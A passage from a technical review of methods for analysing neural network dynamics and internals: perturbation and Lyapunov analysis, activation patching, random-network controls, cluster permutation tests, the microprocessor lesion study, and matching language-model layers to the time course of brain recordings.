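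*The Geometry of Thought* instead fits a rule across generated text. A small network takes the model's state at the start of its written reasoning and predicts the state at the end, skipping the steps in between. On legal questions, an extra trained decoder recovered the right answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, about 10 percentage points above the baselines. The decoder also learned from examples, so part of that accuracy may come from the decoder rather than the predicted state.

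The same paper reports a "universal oscillatory signature", a cosine of about −0.4 between successive changes of state in every subject and at both model sizes. Unrelated states would give −0.5 (see the section on turning angles), so −0.4 mostly indicates that the final-layer states of neighbouring tokens have little in common.

### Small changes during text generation

A third approach is to run the model twice from almost the same starting point and watch the distance between the two runs. In a chaotic system, this distance grows exponentially at first:

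d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(μt)

The number μ is the Lyapunov exponent. If the distance doubles at every token, μ is 0.69, and a difference of 0.001 grows past 1 after ten tokens. Near a fixed point, the exponent is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue's size, so an eigenvalue of 0.98 gives an exponent of −0.02.

Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the embeddings of a prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning. The model always chose the most probable token, so the choice involved no randomness. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first, and the distance between their states could shrink. Then the runs chose different tokens, and their states quickly moved apart.

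The distance jumped rather than growing smoothly, so an exponential curve fitted poorly and the researchers could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. They recommend counting the tokens until the first difference instead. They still regard the behaviour as a sign of chaos.

Choosing the most probable token is enough to produce such jumps. If the two leading candidates have scores of 3.0001 and 3.0000, a change of 0.0002 can swap them without having grown at all, and the two runs then continue different texts. A direct test would force both runs to use the same tokens. If the states still moved apart, the network would be amplifying the difference. The shrinking distances before the first different token suggest that the network often does not amplify it.

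The results are clearer within a single forward pass, where a small change grew in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle ones and shrank towards the end. Doubling the original change doubled the result, as expected if Jacobians describe the process well. The layer-level results also held in a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct.

The researchers traced the growth to the attention and feed-forward layers, both of which can amplify a change. Normalisation counteracts this by removing any part of the change that only lengthens the state and dividing the rest by the state's size. If the state is four times as large, the same change therefore enters the block at a quarter of the size.

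Jaca and colleagues also limited attention so that each token could use only the last w positions. The two runs never separated with w = 1, separated almost at once with very small windows, stayed together with medium windows, and separated after a delay with large ones. They explain the medium case by noting that the altered prompt eventually moves out of reach. This is only part of the explanation, because tokens inside the window carry information from earlier ones, and over 28 layers that information can travel up to 28 times as far as a single layer can reach. The change must also fade along the way. The experiment confirms that attention carries the change forward, although a model restricted to a few positions may write quite different text from a normal one. The changes were also close in size to the arithmetic's rounding errors, so repeating the experiment at higher precision would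 be useful.

### Do looped transformers come to rest?

Looped transformers reuse the same weights on each loop, so Sussillo and Barak's method applies almost unchanged, with F representing one complete loop. Some designs, such as Huginn, supply the input again on every loop, so each text has its own fixed points, much as each frequency did in the sine-wave network.

Suppose the loop has two layers and one unit. The first layer turns x into 0.5x + 3, and the second halves the result, so a whole loop turns x into 0.25x + 1.5. Starting from 10, the state after the first three loops is 4, 2.5 and 2.125, and it approaches 2. Even after the loop has converged, the state keeps alternating between 4 after the first layer and 2 after the second. Each layer's output converges to its own value, as in most of the models that Blayney and colleagues tested. The eigenvalue for a whole loop is 0.25, whichever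 layer we count as the first.

Geiping and colleagues, who introduced Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), followed the states of individual tokens over many loops. Many settled at a fixed point, but some orbited and others kept moving in one direction. They identified these shapes on principal component plots, which can make smooth data look like waves, so it would be useful to check the eigenvalues of the loop as well. A lasting orbit around a fixed point requires a complex eigenvalue with a magnitude of at least 1 at that point, while a complex pair with a magnitude just below 1 would produce a slow inward spiral.

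Looped transformers therefore often settle, but reusing the weights does not guarantee it. A designer could guarantee it by building the network so that every loop brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Each input would then have exactly one fixed point, and the network would always converge to it. The answer could still be wrong, because settling only means that further loops change nothing.

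### Comparing two networks by their rules

Two networks can perform the same computation with states that look quite different. Ostrow and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis to compare the rules instead. For each network, the analyst joins every state to several earlier ones, which makes up for information missing from a single recording and helps a linear rule to fit. The analyst then fits a matrix that predicts the next step. The distance between two networks with matrices A and B is

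distance = min ‖A − C B Cᵀ‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection of the space, and the analyst uses the one that brings the matrices closest together. The double bars here mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Suppose the states of two networks move around the same circle, one by 10 degrees per step and the other by 30. A method that compares the shapes of the two sets of states would show no difference, but the distance between the networks' rules is 0.49. Now suppose two networks each have one unit whose activation falls to 90% of its value at every step and another whose activation falls to 50%, but the second unit's activation is three times as large in one network as in the other. The sets of states then have different shapes, but the distance between the rules is 0.

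In four case studies, Ostrow and colleagues found that the method could distinguish recurrent networks with equivalent dynamics from those without, while comparisons of the states' geometry could not. It could also separate networks by the learning rule used to train them, without being given labels. The method uses more of the fitted rule than Kayal and Dashti's comparison, which keeps the directions of the modes but discards their eigenvalues.

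Allowing only rotations and reflections affects the result when a matrix is non-normal. The rule that turns (a, b) into (0.9a + b, 0.5b) has the same eigenvalues as the pair of separate units above, 0.9 and 0.5, and so the same time constants. But the distance between the two rules is 0.85, more than between the two circles. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Someone studying sensitivity to small changes would want to count the rules as different, because only the non-normal one can amplify a displacement before it decays.

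Inputs can also distort the comparison. If a network receives a new word at every step and the fit leaves out the words, their effects become part of the fitted rule. Two copies of the same network could then seem different because one was given legal documents and the other recipes. Giving both the same texts avoids the most obvious form of this problem, and including the input in the regression addresses it more directly.

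## Checking a result with controls, retrained networks and interventions

If a probe for the river meaning of "bank" starts to work at layer 12 of one network, the result could reflect a real step in the computation, an accident of that network's initialization, or something any network with the same architecture would show. The analyst should first decide what the result is meant to apply to, then compare it with controls and correct for the number of steps tested. Interventions should come last, because an effect that also appears in an untrained network is rarely worth testing with one.

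### What counts as one observation

Repeated runs on the same input add no evidence, because the activations do not change. Each independent input is one observation when the claim is about a single network, such as Llama 3.1 8B. For a claim about a network design or training method, each trained network is one observation, however many sentences it has processed.

Suppose five networks differ only in their random starting weights, and the river meaning becomes readable at layers 10, 12, 12, 14 and 17. The mean is 13, with a standard error of about 1.2 layers. Testing more sentences would make each network's figure more precise but would not remove the differences between the networks.

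Retrained copies of a network can differ greatly in their activations. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer image network on photographs from ten categories, changing only the starting weights. All ten copies classified 84 to 86% of new photographs correctly. At every layer, they measured the distances between the activations for 1,000 test images, then squared the correlation between two networks' distances to get their shared variance. The copies largely agreed in the first layer, but their shared variance fell to 44% by the last. It fell only to 71% in a second design, and its lowest value in AlexNet was 62%.

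The overall layout was much more similar across the copies. For the average activations of the ten categories, the shared variance in the last layer was 88%. The copies differed mostly in where individual photographs lay within their category, so a finding about group averages may carry over to other networks better than one about single inputs.

Mehrer and colleagues recommend testing several networks, as researchers would test several participants in an experiment. Most researchers can't afford to retrain a large language model ten times. They can repeat the analysis on other published models, but those usually differ in design and training data as well as starting weights.

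The unit of evidence also determines what to average before a test. *Diffusion Inverse Filtering* trained classifiers from five random starts on brain recordings from ten people. It averaged the five accuracies for each person and tested the ten averages, since treating all 50 accuracies as independent would have overstated the evidence. Picking the best network also overstates the evidence. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, five retrained copies of a network that detects a parasite had AUCs from 0.916 to 0.961. One results table gives the best copy's figures, but the paper uses the mean, 0.934, to estimate expected performance.

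### What each control rules out

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of networks produce similar false findings, and proposes to repeat each analysis on B networks with random weights:

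p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. An analyst who tests 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 12 needs at least 239 random networks for any layer to reach significance.

The paper applied this test to BERT. Linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy at every layer. They did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in later layers. Probes for part of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

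A random network still gives each word its own vector, and a probe can learn which vectors belong to words such as "awful". A high score from random networks therefore shows that a probe can do well on the task largely from vocabulary, but the trained layers may still contain relevant information.

A narrower control keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers. In Pythia-160M, probes on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the last layers, probes on the trained network explained clearly more variance than probes on the randomised one, so the trained layers contribute something, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

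| Control | What it keeps | If the effect disappears, it was not due to |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input texts | Architecture and vocabulary alone |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Also the contents of the embeddings | The embeddings alone |
| Trained weights in shuffled order | The sizes of the weights | The sizes of the weights alone |
| Words in shuffled order | The trained network and the vocabulary | Vocabulary alone |

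Results from shuffled text need some care to interpret, because the text is unlike most of the network's training data. An effect may disappear because the text is unusual, even if the effect doesn't depend on word order.

Controls can also establish a baseline for a network's performance. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders and averages 337 points. With shuffled weights, it averaged 129. The trained network still averaged 175 when it received noise instead of the game, compared with 148 for random play. Roughly 160 of its 337 points therefore depend on input from the game.

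Matched inputs differ in only one respect, as far as possible. "He fished from the bank" and "He borrowed from the bank" have the same length and the same last word, so a difference in activations at "bank" cannot come from length or the last word. It could still come from "fished" being rarer than "borrowed", so it helps to use many pairs with different verbs. Checking the shape of a trajectory requires a different kind of control, such as a simulated random walk.

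### Testing many steps at once

Fernando and Guitchounts's recordings of Llama 3.1 8B had 64 points per text. If two groups of sentences do not differ and the tests are independent, 64 tests at a 5% threshold give about three false positives on average and a 96% chance of at least one. Dividing the threshold by 64 corrects for this, but each test then has to reach p < 0.0008, and a weak effect spread over ten layers might not reach that in any of them.

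The cluster-based permutation test makes use of the fact that real effects often cover several neighbouring steps. *Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli*, an EEG study, applied it to neighbouring electrodes and moments. For matched sentence pairs in a network, the procedure is as follows:

1. At each step, calculate the difference within each pair, then divide the average difference by its standard error to get a t-value.
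2. Keep the steps where t is beyond a threshold, such as 2 in either direction, and join neighbours with the same sign into clusters.
3. Add up the t-values in each cluster to get its mass.
4. Swap the two labels in a random selection of pairs, repeat the first three steps, and write down the largest mass, ignoring its sign.
5. Do this thousands of times, and count how often the largest mass is at least as large as that of the real cluster.

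Suppose the t-values at eight steps are 0.4, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 2.2, 0.7, −0.3 and 3.1. Steps 2 to 5 form a cluster with a mass of 10.0, and step 8 forms one with a mass of 3.1. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles produce a mass of at least 10.0 and 310 produce at least 3.1, the p-values are about 0.02 and 0.31. The longer cluster passes the test even though the highest single t-value is at step 8.

Each swap has to cover a pair's whole trajectory. The residual stream carries activations forward, so a chance difference at layer 10 usually persists at layer 11. Shuffling each layer separately would break up these runs of chance differences and make long clusters seem rarer under chance than they are. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain*, an MEG study, similarly kept or reversed the sign of each participant's whole time course. Its test measured a cluster by its number of time points, which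 favours long, weak effects and can miss short, strong ones.

If networks are the units, the analyst instead reverses the sign of each network's whole difference curve. Five networks allow only 32 combinations of signs. Reversing every sign in the real combination gives the same mass, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/32, or 0.0625. A p below 0.05 requires at least six networks.

A significant result means that the two groups differ somewhere among the tested steps, but it does not establish when. The extent of a cluster depends on the threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 would reduce the cluster to steps 3 and 4. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* therefore advises against reporting that a significant cluster occurred in a specific area between two specific times. To estimate when an effect starts, the MEG study used bootstrapping,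 which repeatedly redraws the participants at random, with repeats, and finds the onset each time. The resulting range shows how much the onset depends on the sample. It does not correct for the delay when an effect builds up gradually and crosses the threshold long after it began.

### Replacing an activation at a chosen step

An effect that passes these checks may still not contribute to the output. Activation patching tests this by overwriting activations in one run with those saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention, and warns that its results are easy to misinterpret.

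The simplest version uses two prompts and three passes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". After running both, the analyst runs the target prompt again with one state from the source run in place of its own. If D is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", the size of the effect is

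effect = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

If D is 6 for the source, −4 for the target and 1 for the patched run, the effect is 5/10, or 0.5. Sometimes many words count as the same answer. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) handles this by adding up the probabilities of all continuations that fit one meaning, before and after the intervention.

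Repeating the replacement at every layer shows when the network uses the information. Suppose the source contains "He fished from the bank", the target contains "He borrowed from the bank", and both sentences are followed by a question about what kind of bank it was. An analyst who copies only the state at "bank" might get these results.

| Depth of the copied state | 0 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
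| Effect on the answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

At depth 0 the two states are identical, so copying one over the other has no effect. By depth 12 the state contains much of the river meaning. From depth 24 on, changing the state no longer has an effect, so the information later words use from it must have reached them before then, mostly after depth 16. A probe might still read the river meaning perfectly at depth 24. The effect need not reach 1 at any depth, because information from "fished" can also reach later words directly.

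The result can depend on what the analyst substitutes for the original activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages, random values and activations from another input. Zeros may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, so a wrong answer could mean only that the computation broke down. Activations from another input are more natural, but their combination with the remaining original activations may not be. In the example, the state at "bank" indicates a river while the states before it are about borrowing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing only part of a state activated a different pathway from the one under study.

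Two extra runs help to catch such problems. Replacing a state with itself should change nothing, so if the answer changes, the code contains a mistake. Replacing the state at "bank" in one river sentence with the state at "bank" from another river sentence should hardly change the answer. If the answer changes a lot, the replacement is disrupting the network regardless of the word's meaning.

A gentler test is to add a small vector to a state. For example, the analyst can add a vector along the direction that a probe uses for "river", then measure how far the changed run differs from the original at each later layer. The analyst should also test random vectors of the same length. If the probe's direction raises the score for the river answer by 0.8 and random directions change it by 0.1 on average, the probe's direction matters. It is better to record the scores than only the answer, because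 a vector too small to change the answer can still change the scores.

If removing a component changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the network does not use it. Suppose two parts of layer 12 both write the river meaning into the stream, and later layers need only one of them. The answer then changes only if the analyst removes both. Later layers can also increase their own contribution after a removal, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect. Recording those layers during the intervention shows whether this happens. The analyst can also hold them at their normal outputs to measure the component's direct effect. Path patching is more specific still, since it replaces only what one component passes to another.

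### Jonas and Kording's microprocessor

A result can pass all of these checks and still explain little about how a system works. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined neuroscientists trying to understand a computer with their usual methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip and built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in this simulation and treated the games as three behaviours.

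The researchers knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts of the chip needed to carry it out. An arithmetic unit might then add two numbers held in small stores called registers and save the result. The arithmetic unit consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

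| Analysis | What it returned | What Jonas and Kording knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "cell types", some of which store values or control registers | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling each transistor in turn | 186 transistors that only one game needs | Transistors perform simple functions, not games |
| Relating activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
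| Comparing 64 transistors at once | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Averaging activity by region and computing its spectrum | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | Some true influences and some errors | The accumulator, a register for results, does affect the other registers |
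| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | These signals say little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each of three games drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200 and stopped one in 186. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to claim the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor, because a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs may belong to an adder that only that game uses while it starts up. They add that the same experiment could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

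The chip's spectra looked much like those from brains. Power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which neuroscientists often interpret as a sign that a system is poised between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording had expected sharper peaks, and they see little reason to interpret the chip's spectra this way.

Granger causality, the prediction test, correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

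The researchers chose six components for the last analysis because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then correlated each component with 25 known signals and showed the clearest matches. A few strong correlations among 150 are not surprising, although the clock and read-write signals are real. Someone analyzing a brain would not have had a list of known signals for comparison.

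Jonas and Kording judged the analyses by whether they led towards the processor's hierarchy of modules, gates and transistors. None came close, even with complete, noise-free data. They acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor, that nobody was playing the games, and that they tested only a naive use of each method. They also expect better theories would have helped, since someone who knows about adders can look for them.

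*Testing our tools* (2016), a blog post about an early version of the study, welcomed it as a test of neuroscience's methods on a system whose workings are known. According to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), the Economist's cover called those methods "faulty", a stronger claim than a naive use of them could support. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the methods' failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do what. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a goal for neuroscientists that combines interventions with a short description of the system, so a complete stored simulation would not count as understanding.

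Fakhar and Hilgetag responded specifically to the lesion experiment. In their Space Invaders network, silencing neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Presumably the neuron disturbs the rest of the network when it lacks that connection, but not when it is silent.

They then disabled many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, which is its average contribution when neurons are added to the network in random order. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to score 100 points. Disabling just one leaves the score at 100, so testing them one at a time makes both seem useless. When they are added in random order, the first adds 100 points and the second adds none. Each comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 50. Neuron 0 was the most important in the network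 by this measure.

Shapley values correct for redundancy, but they only rank neurons and do not describe what any of them computes. Calculating them also involves disabling many neurons at once, which takes the network further from its normal states. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's internal mechanisms to find out why neuron 0 mattered. They traced the most important contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

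## Matching network layers to the time course of brain signals

Suppose a person hears "He fished from the bank" while electrodes record from the surface of the brain, and Llama 3.1 8B processes the same sentence. If both reach the riverbank meaning of "bank" in stages, activations from deeper layers might match later brain activity. To test this, researchers have to relate layers to times in the brain recording. Most use an encoding model, a regression that predicts a brain signal from a network's activations.

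### One encoding model for every layer and lag

For a single electrode, the model is

y_i(τ) = w·h_i(l) + b + error

Here y_i(τ) is the signal τ milliseconds after word i begins, and h_i(l) is the list of activations at layer l for that word. The delay τ is called the lag. The procedure has six steps:

1. Present the same story or images to people and to the network, and note when each word or image begins.
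2. Save the activations of every layer for each word, and reduce them to a manageable number with a separate principal component analysis for each layer.
3. For each electrode, layer and lag, fit w and b on part of the words.
4. Predict the signal for the remaining words, and correlate the predictions with the recording.
5. Divide each score by the noise ceiling at that lag, an estimate of the best score any model could reach.
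6. Find the lag at which each layer scores highest, and correlate these best lags with the layer numbers.

The last number is the lag-layer correlation. If four successive layers have best lags of 100, 150, 150 and 250 milliseconds, the correlation is 0.92. A positive value means that deeper layers tend to match later brain activity.

### What a perfect model would score

Brain recordings contain noise that no model can predict, so even a perfect model scores below 1. Suppose an electrode's response varies between words with a variance of 1, and noise adds a variance of 3. Two recordings of the same words then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A perfect model would predict the response without the noise, so its correlation with one recording would be √0.25, or 0.5, which is the noise ceiling. A model that scores 0.3 reaches 60% of this ceiling. Dividing by the correlation between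 recordings, 0.25, would give 120%, which is impossible for a true fraction of the ceiling.

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling from repeated presentations. Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, used EEG recordings of ten people who saw each of 200 test images 80 times. They split the 80 responses at random into two halves, averaged each half, and repeated this 100 times. The correlation between the halves is a lower bound because both halves contain noise. The correlation between one half and the average of all 80 is an upper bound because the half is part of that average. If each half had the variances in the example, the bounds would be 0.25 and 0.79, and the true ceiling would be 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.2, the bounds would be 0.83 and 0.96.

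The ceiling also varies with lag, which can shift a layer's best lag. In this made-up example, the recording is cleanest 100 milliseconds after the word begins.

| | 0 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Early layer, score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Early layer, share of ceiling | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Late layer, score | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
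| Late layer, share of ceiling | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Both layers' raw scores are highest at 100 milliseconds. Dividing the scores by the ceiling moves the late layer's best lag to 300 milliseconds. Division can also create false peaks, because a chance score of 0.01 may become 100% where the ceiling is close to zero. The search for the best lag should therefore leave out moments without a reliable signal.

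### Comparing distances instead of fitting a regression

Representational similarity analysis compares network layers with brain signals without using regression. For each layer, the analyst measures how different the activations are for every pair of stimuli. The analyst then does the same for the brain signals at each moment, using all electrodes together, and correlates the two lists of differences.

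Suppose a layer's distances are 1 for a chair and a table, 4 for a chair and a dog, and 5 for a table and a dog. For the same pairs, the distances between brain signals are 3, 1 and 2 at 100 milliseconds, and 2, 6 and 7 at 200 milliseconds. The rank correlation with the layer is −0.5 at 100 milliseconds and 1 at 200, so the layer matches the brain signals better at 200 milliseconds. Repeating this at every moment gives a time course of correlations for each layer, much like the scores of the encoding models.

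The best-known early use of this method in time-resolved work is by Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics of human visual object recognition*. They compared an eight-layer image network with MEG and fMRI recordings of people looking at 118 pictures of objects. Deeper layers matched later MEG signals and brain areas further along the visual pathway. This order depended on training the network to recognise real-world categories, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

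Because the method has no weights to fit, it can work with a few dozen stimuli, but it also can't give less weight to irrelevant units. If only 10 of 1,000 units contain what a brain area represents, a regression can give those units large weights, while the distances mostly reflect the other 990. The number of pairs can also overstate the amount of data. For example, 55 images give 1,485 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each image appears in 54 of them. Estimates of how well a result would hold for new images should therefore resample images, not pairs.

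### Goldstein and colleagues' study of a spoken story

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) used encoding models to test whether the order of a language model's layers matches the order of events in the brain. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers measured signal power between 70 and 200 hertz, which closely follows how strongly nearby neurons fire.

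They selected electrodes whose signal they could predict from GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. Choosing electrodes that GPT-2 predicted well would have favoured the model under test. Seven of the patients had a total of 93 suitable electrodes in the four areas of interest.

Goldstein and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each word, they took activations from the previous word's position, before the network had received the word itself. In "He fished from the bank", for example, the activations paired with "bank" come from "the". The researchers reduced each layer's activations to 50 components and tested 161 lags, from 2 seconds before the word began to 2 seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds. This gives 7,728 combinations of layer and lag for each electrode. At each lag they averaged the signal over 200 milliseconds, so neighbouring lags share most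 of their data.

The researchers averaged the scores over the electrodes in each area and found the lag at which each layer scored highest. For display, they scaled each layer's curve to a peak of 1. This makes the timing easier to compare but does not correct for a ceiling that changes with the lag. The main analysis covered 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as the most probable next word, and a second covered 1,808 words that were not among its top five predictions.

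| Area | Electrodes | Lag-layer correlation, predicted words | Lag-layer correlation, unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

For predicted words, deeper layers matched later activity in three of the four areas. In the inferior frontal gyrus, all 48 layers predicted the signal, and layer 22 predicted it best. The time of the best match varied most across layers in the temporal pole, from about 100 milliseconds before the word began for layer 1 to about 400 milliseconds after for layer 48. It varied less in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and less still in the middle superior temporal gyrus. Goldstein and colleagues connect this with earlier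 evidence that higher language areas combine information over longer periods.

They report the same pattern with Llama 2, which has 32 layers, so the result does not depend on one network. But they used the same patients and story, so the order might not appear with other listeners or texts.

### Could a handover between words explain the order?

Because the activations come from the previous word's position, the first layers mainly represent that word, while the last layers represent the network's prediction of the current word. Early layers might therefore match brain activity left over from the previous word, and late layers might match the response to the current one. If the middle layers were just mixtures of the two words, the best-matching lag could shift steadily across layers even if the brain and the network processed language in entirely different ways.

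Goldstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the 46 middle layers with blends of the first and last layers, such as 70% of the first and 30% of the last. They drew 10,000 sets of 46 blends, put each set in order, and repeated the analysis. The real layers had higher lag-layer correlations than the blends (p < 0.01), and the researchers conclude that the network's nonlinear processing matters.

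This control rules out a linear mixture, but the blends do not test whether the transition from one word to the next follows a curve, with some units switching early and others late. The p-value reflects only variation in the choice of blends, because all 10,000 sets use the same patients and words. It therefore does not show how likely the difference is to reappear with new listeners.

In another test, the researchers asked whether early and late layers predict brain signals only because they resemble the best layer. For each word, they subtracted from a layer's activations the part that pointed in the same direction as layer 22's activations. The best lags in the inferior frontal gyrus still followed the same order. They infer that each layer contributes its own information, but the subtraction removes too little to establish this. For example, if layer 22 has activations (a, b) for each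 word and another layer has (−b, a), the two vectors are always at right angles and the subtraction removes nothing, yet a regression would predict the signal equally well from either layer. A stricter test would first predict each layer's activations from layer 22 across all words, then use only the remainder.

### How many independent layers are there?

To test the significance of the correlation of 0.85, Goldstein and colleagues shuffled the layer numbers 100,000 times while keeping the best lags fixed. This gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000, and a standard formula for correlations gave a far smaller one. Both methods treat the 48 layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers have similar activations because of the residual stream, so they will tend to have similar best lags. Goldstein and colleagues found that some groups of layers peaked at the same lag. They suggest that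 the network's layers may not match transitions in the brain one for one, or that the recordings were too coarse to separate them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 48 layers form four blocks of 12, that all layers in a block share the same best lag, and that the four lags are equally spaced. The blocks can occur in 24 orders. The correct order, in which lag increases with depth, gives a lag-layer correlation of 0.97, and no other order gives more than 0.77. A correlation of 0.85 or higher would therefore arise by chance once in 24 times, or about 4%. Shuffling the 48 layers individually breaks up the blocks and makes the same result look far rarer. With only two blocks of 24, the correlation is 0.87 whenever the second block has the later lag, which would happen by chance half the time.

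The true number of independent steps could be well above four, and other parts of the study do not rely on counting layers. The most useful is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much the best lag changes per layer while letting this slope differ between electrodes and between patients. The average slope was positive (p < 0.001). If chance similarities between layers had produced the order separately in each electrode, some slopes would have been positive and others negative, and the average would have been harder to distinguish from zero. But the model assumes the same average slope in all four areas, so it does not test the order within each area. All the patients heard the same story, so the model also cannot correct for chance effects that they share.

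The middle superior temporal gyrus serves as a kind of control. The same layers, words and procedure produced no clear order there, even though the network's middle layers predicted that area especially well. The method therefore does not automatically produce the order seen in the other areas.

The unpredicted words allow another check, since they do not overlap with the predicted ones. The correlation hardly changed in the inferior frontal gyrus, so the result there is the best supported of the three. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus, it fell from 0.92 to 0.09. The order of the layers there may depend on the network having predicted the right word, since otherwise its last layers represent a different word from the one the patient hears. But the p-value for predicted words in that area was below 1 in 10^19, and if it could be taken at face value, I would expect the result to hold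 up better than this. The general claim that the findings held for unpredicted words is too strong for this area.

The small number of levels also weakens a comparison with traditional linguistics. Goldstein and colleagues built separate descriptions of each word's sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well than the language model did, and the lags at which they predicted it best did not follow the expected order (p > 0.1). But with only four levels, a perfect order would have a p-value of 0.04 in a shuffling test, and an order with one neighbouring pair swapped would have 0.17. The non-significant result with four levels therefore can't be fairly compared with the significant result with 48 layers.

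A test across patients would avoid the problem of counting layers. The analyst would calculate one slope for each patient and then randomly reverse the signs of the slopes, as in the test for retrained networks. With seven patients, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. This is much larger than the published p-values, but the test would provide some evidence about other listeners.

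Two published p-values for the middle superior temporal gyrus are also puzzling. The formula gives 0.09 and the shuffling test gives less than 0.02, although both are for the same correlation of −0.24 and should nearly agree. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues published a correction in April 2026 (*Author Correction*), and the study's figures are worth checking against it before reuse.

### Depth and latency in vision

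Four image studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether deeper layers match later brain activity. The clearest support comes from *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026), which used representational similarity analysis to compare a range of image networks with EEG recordings from 61 adults. The adults looked at 55 street scenes from Berlin, each shown nine times for 3 seconds each time.

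Each layer's latency is the average time over the part of its time course above half of the maximum, weighted by the strength of the match. This average is more stable than the time of the single highest point. Deeper layers matched later brain activity in 9 of the 11 models with enough layers to test, and the rank correlation between depth and latency averaged 0.66 (p = 0.002). The correlation was negative but not significant in the other two, both versions of the SigLIP model.

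The test across models used one correlation per model, so similar layers within a model could not inflate the number of observations. The models are not fully independent either, since they share viewers and scenes, and several have similar designs. If each model were equally likely to show a positive or negative correlation, at least nine of 11 would be positive about 3% of the time.

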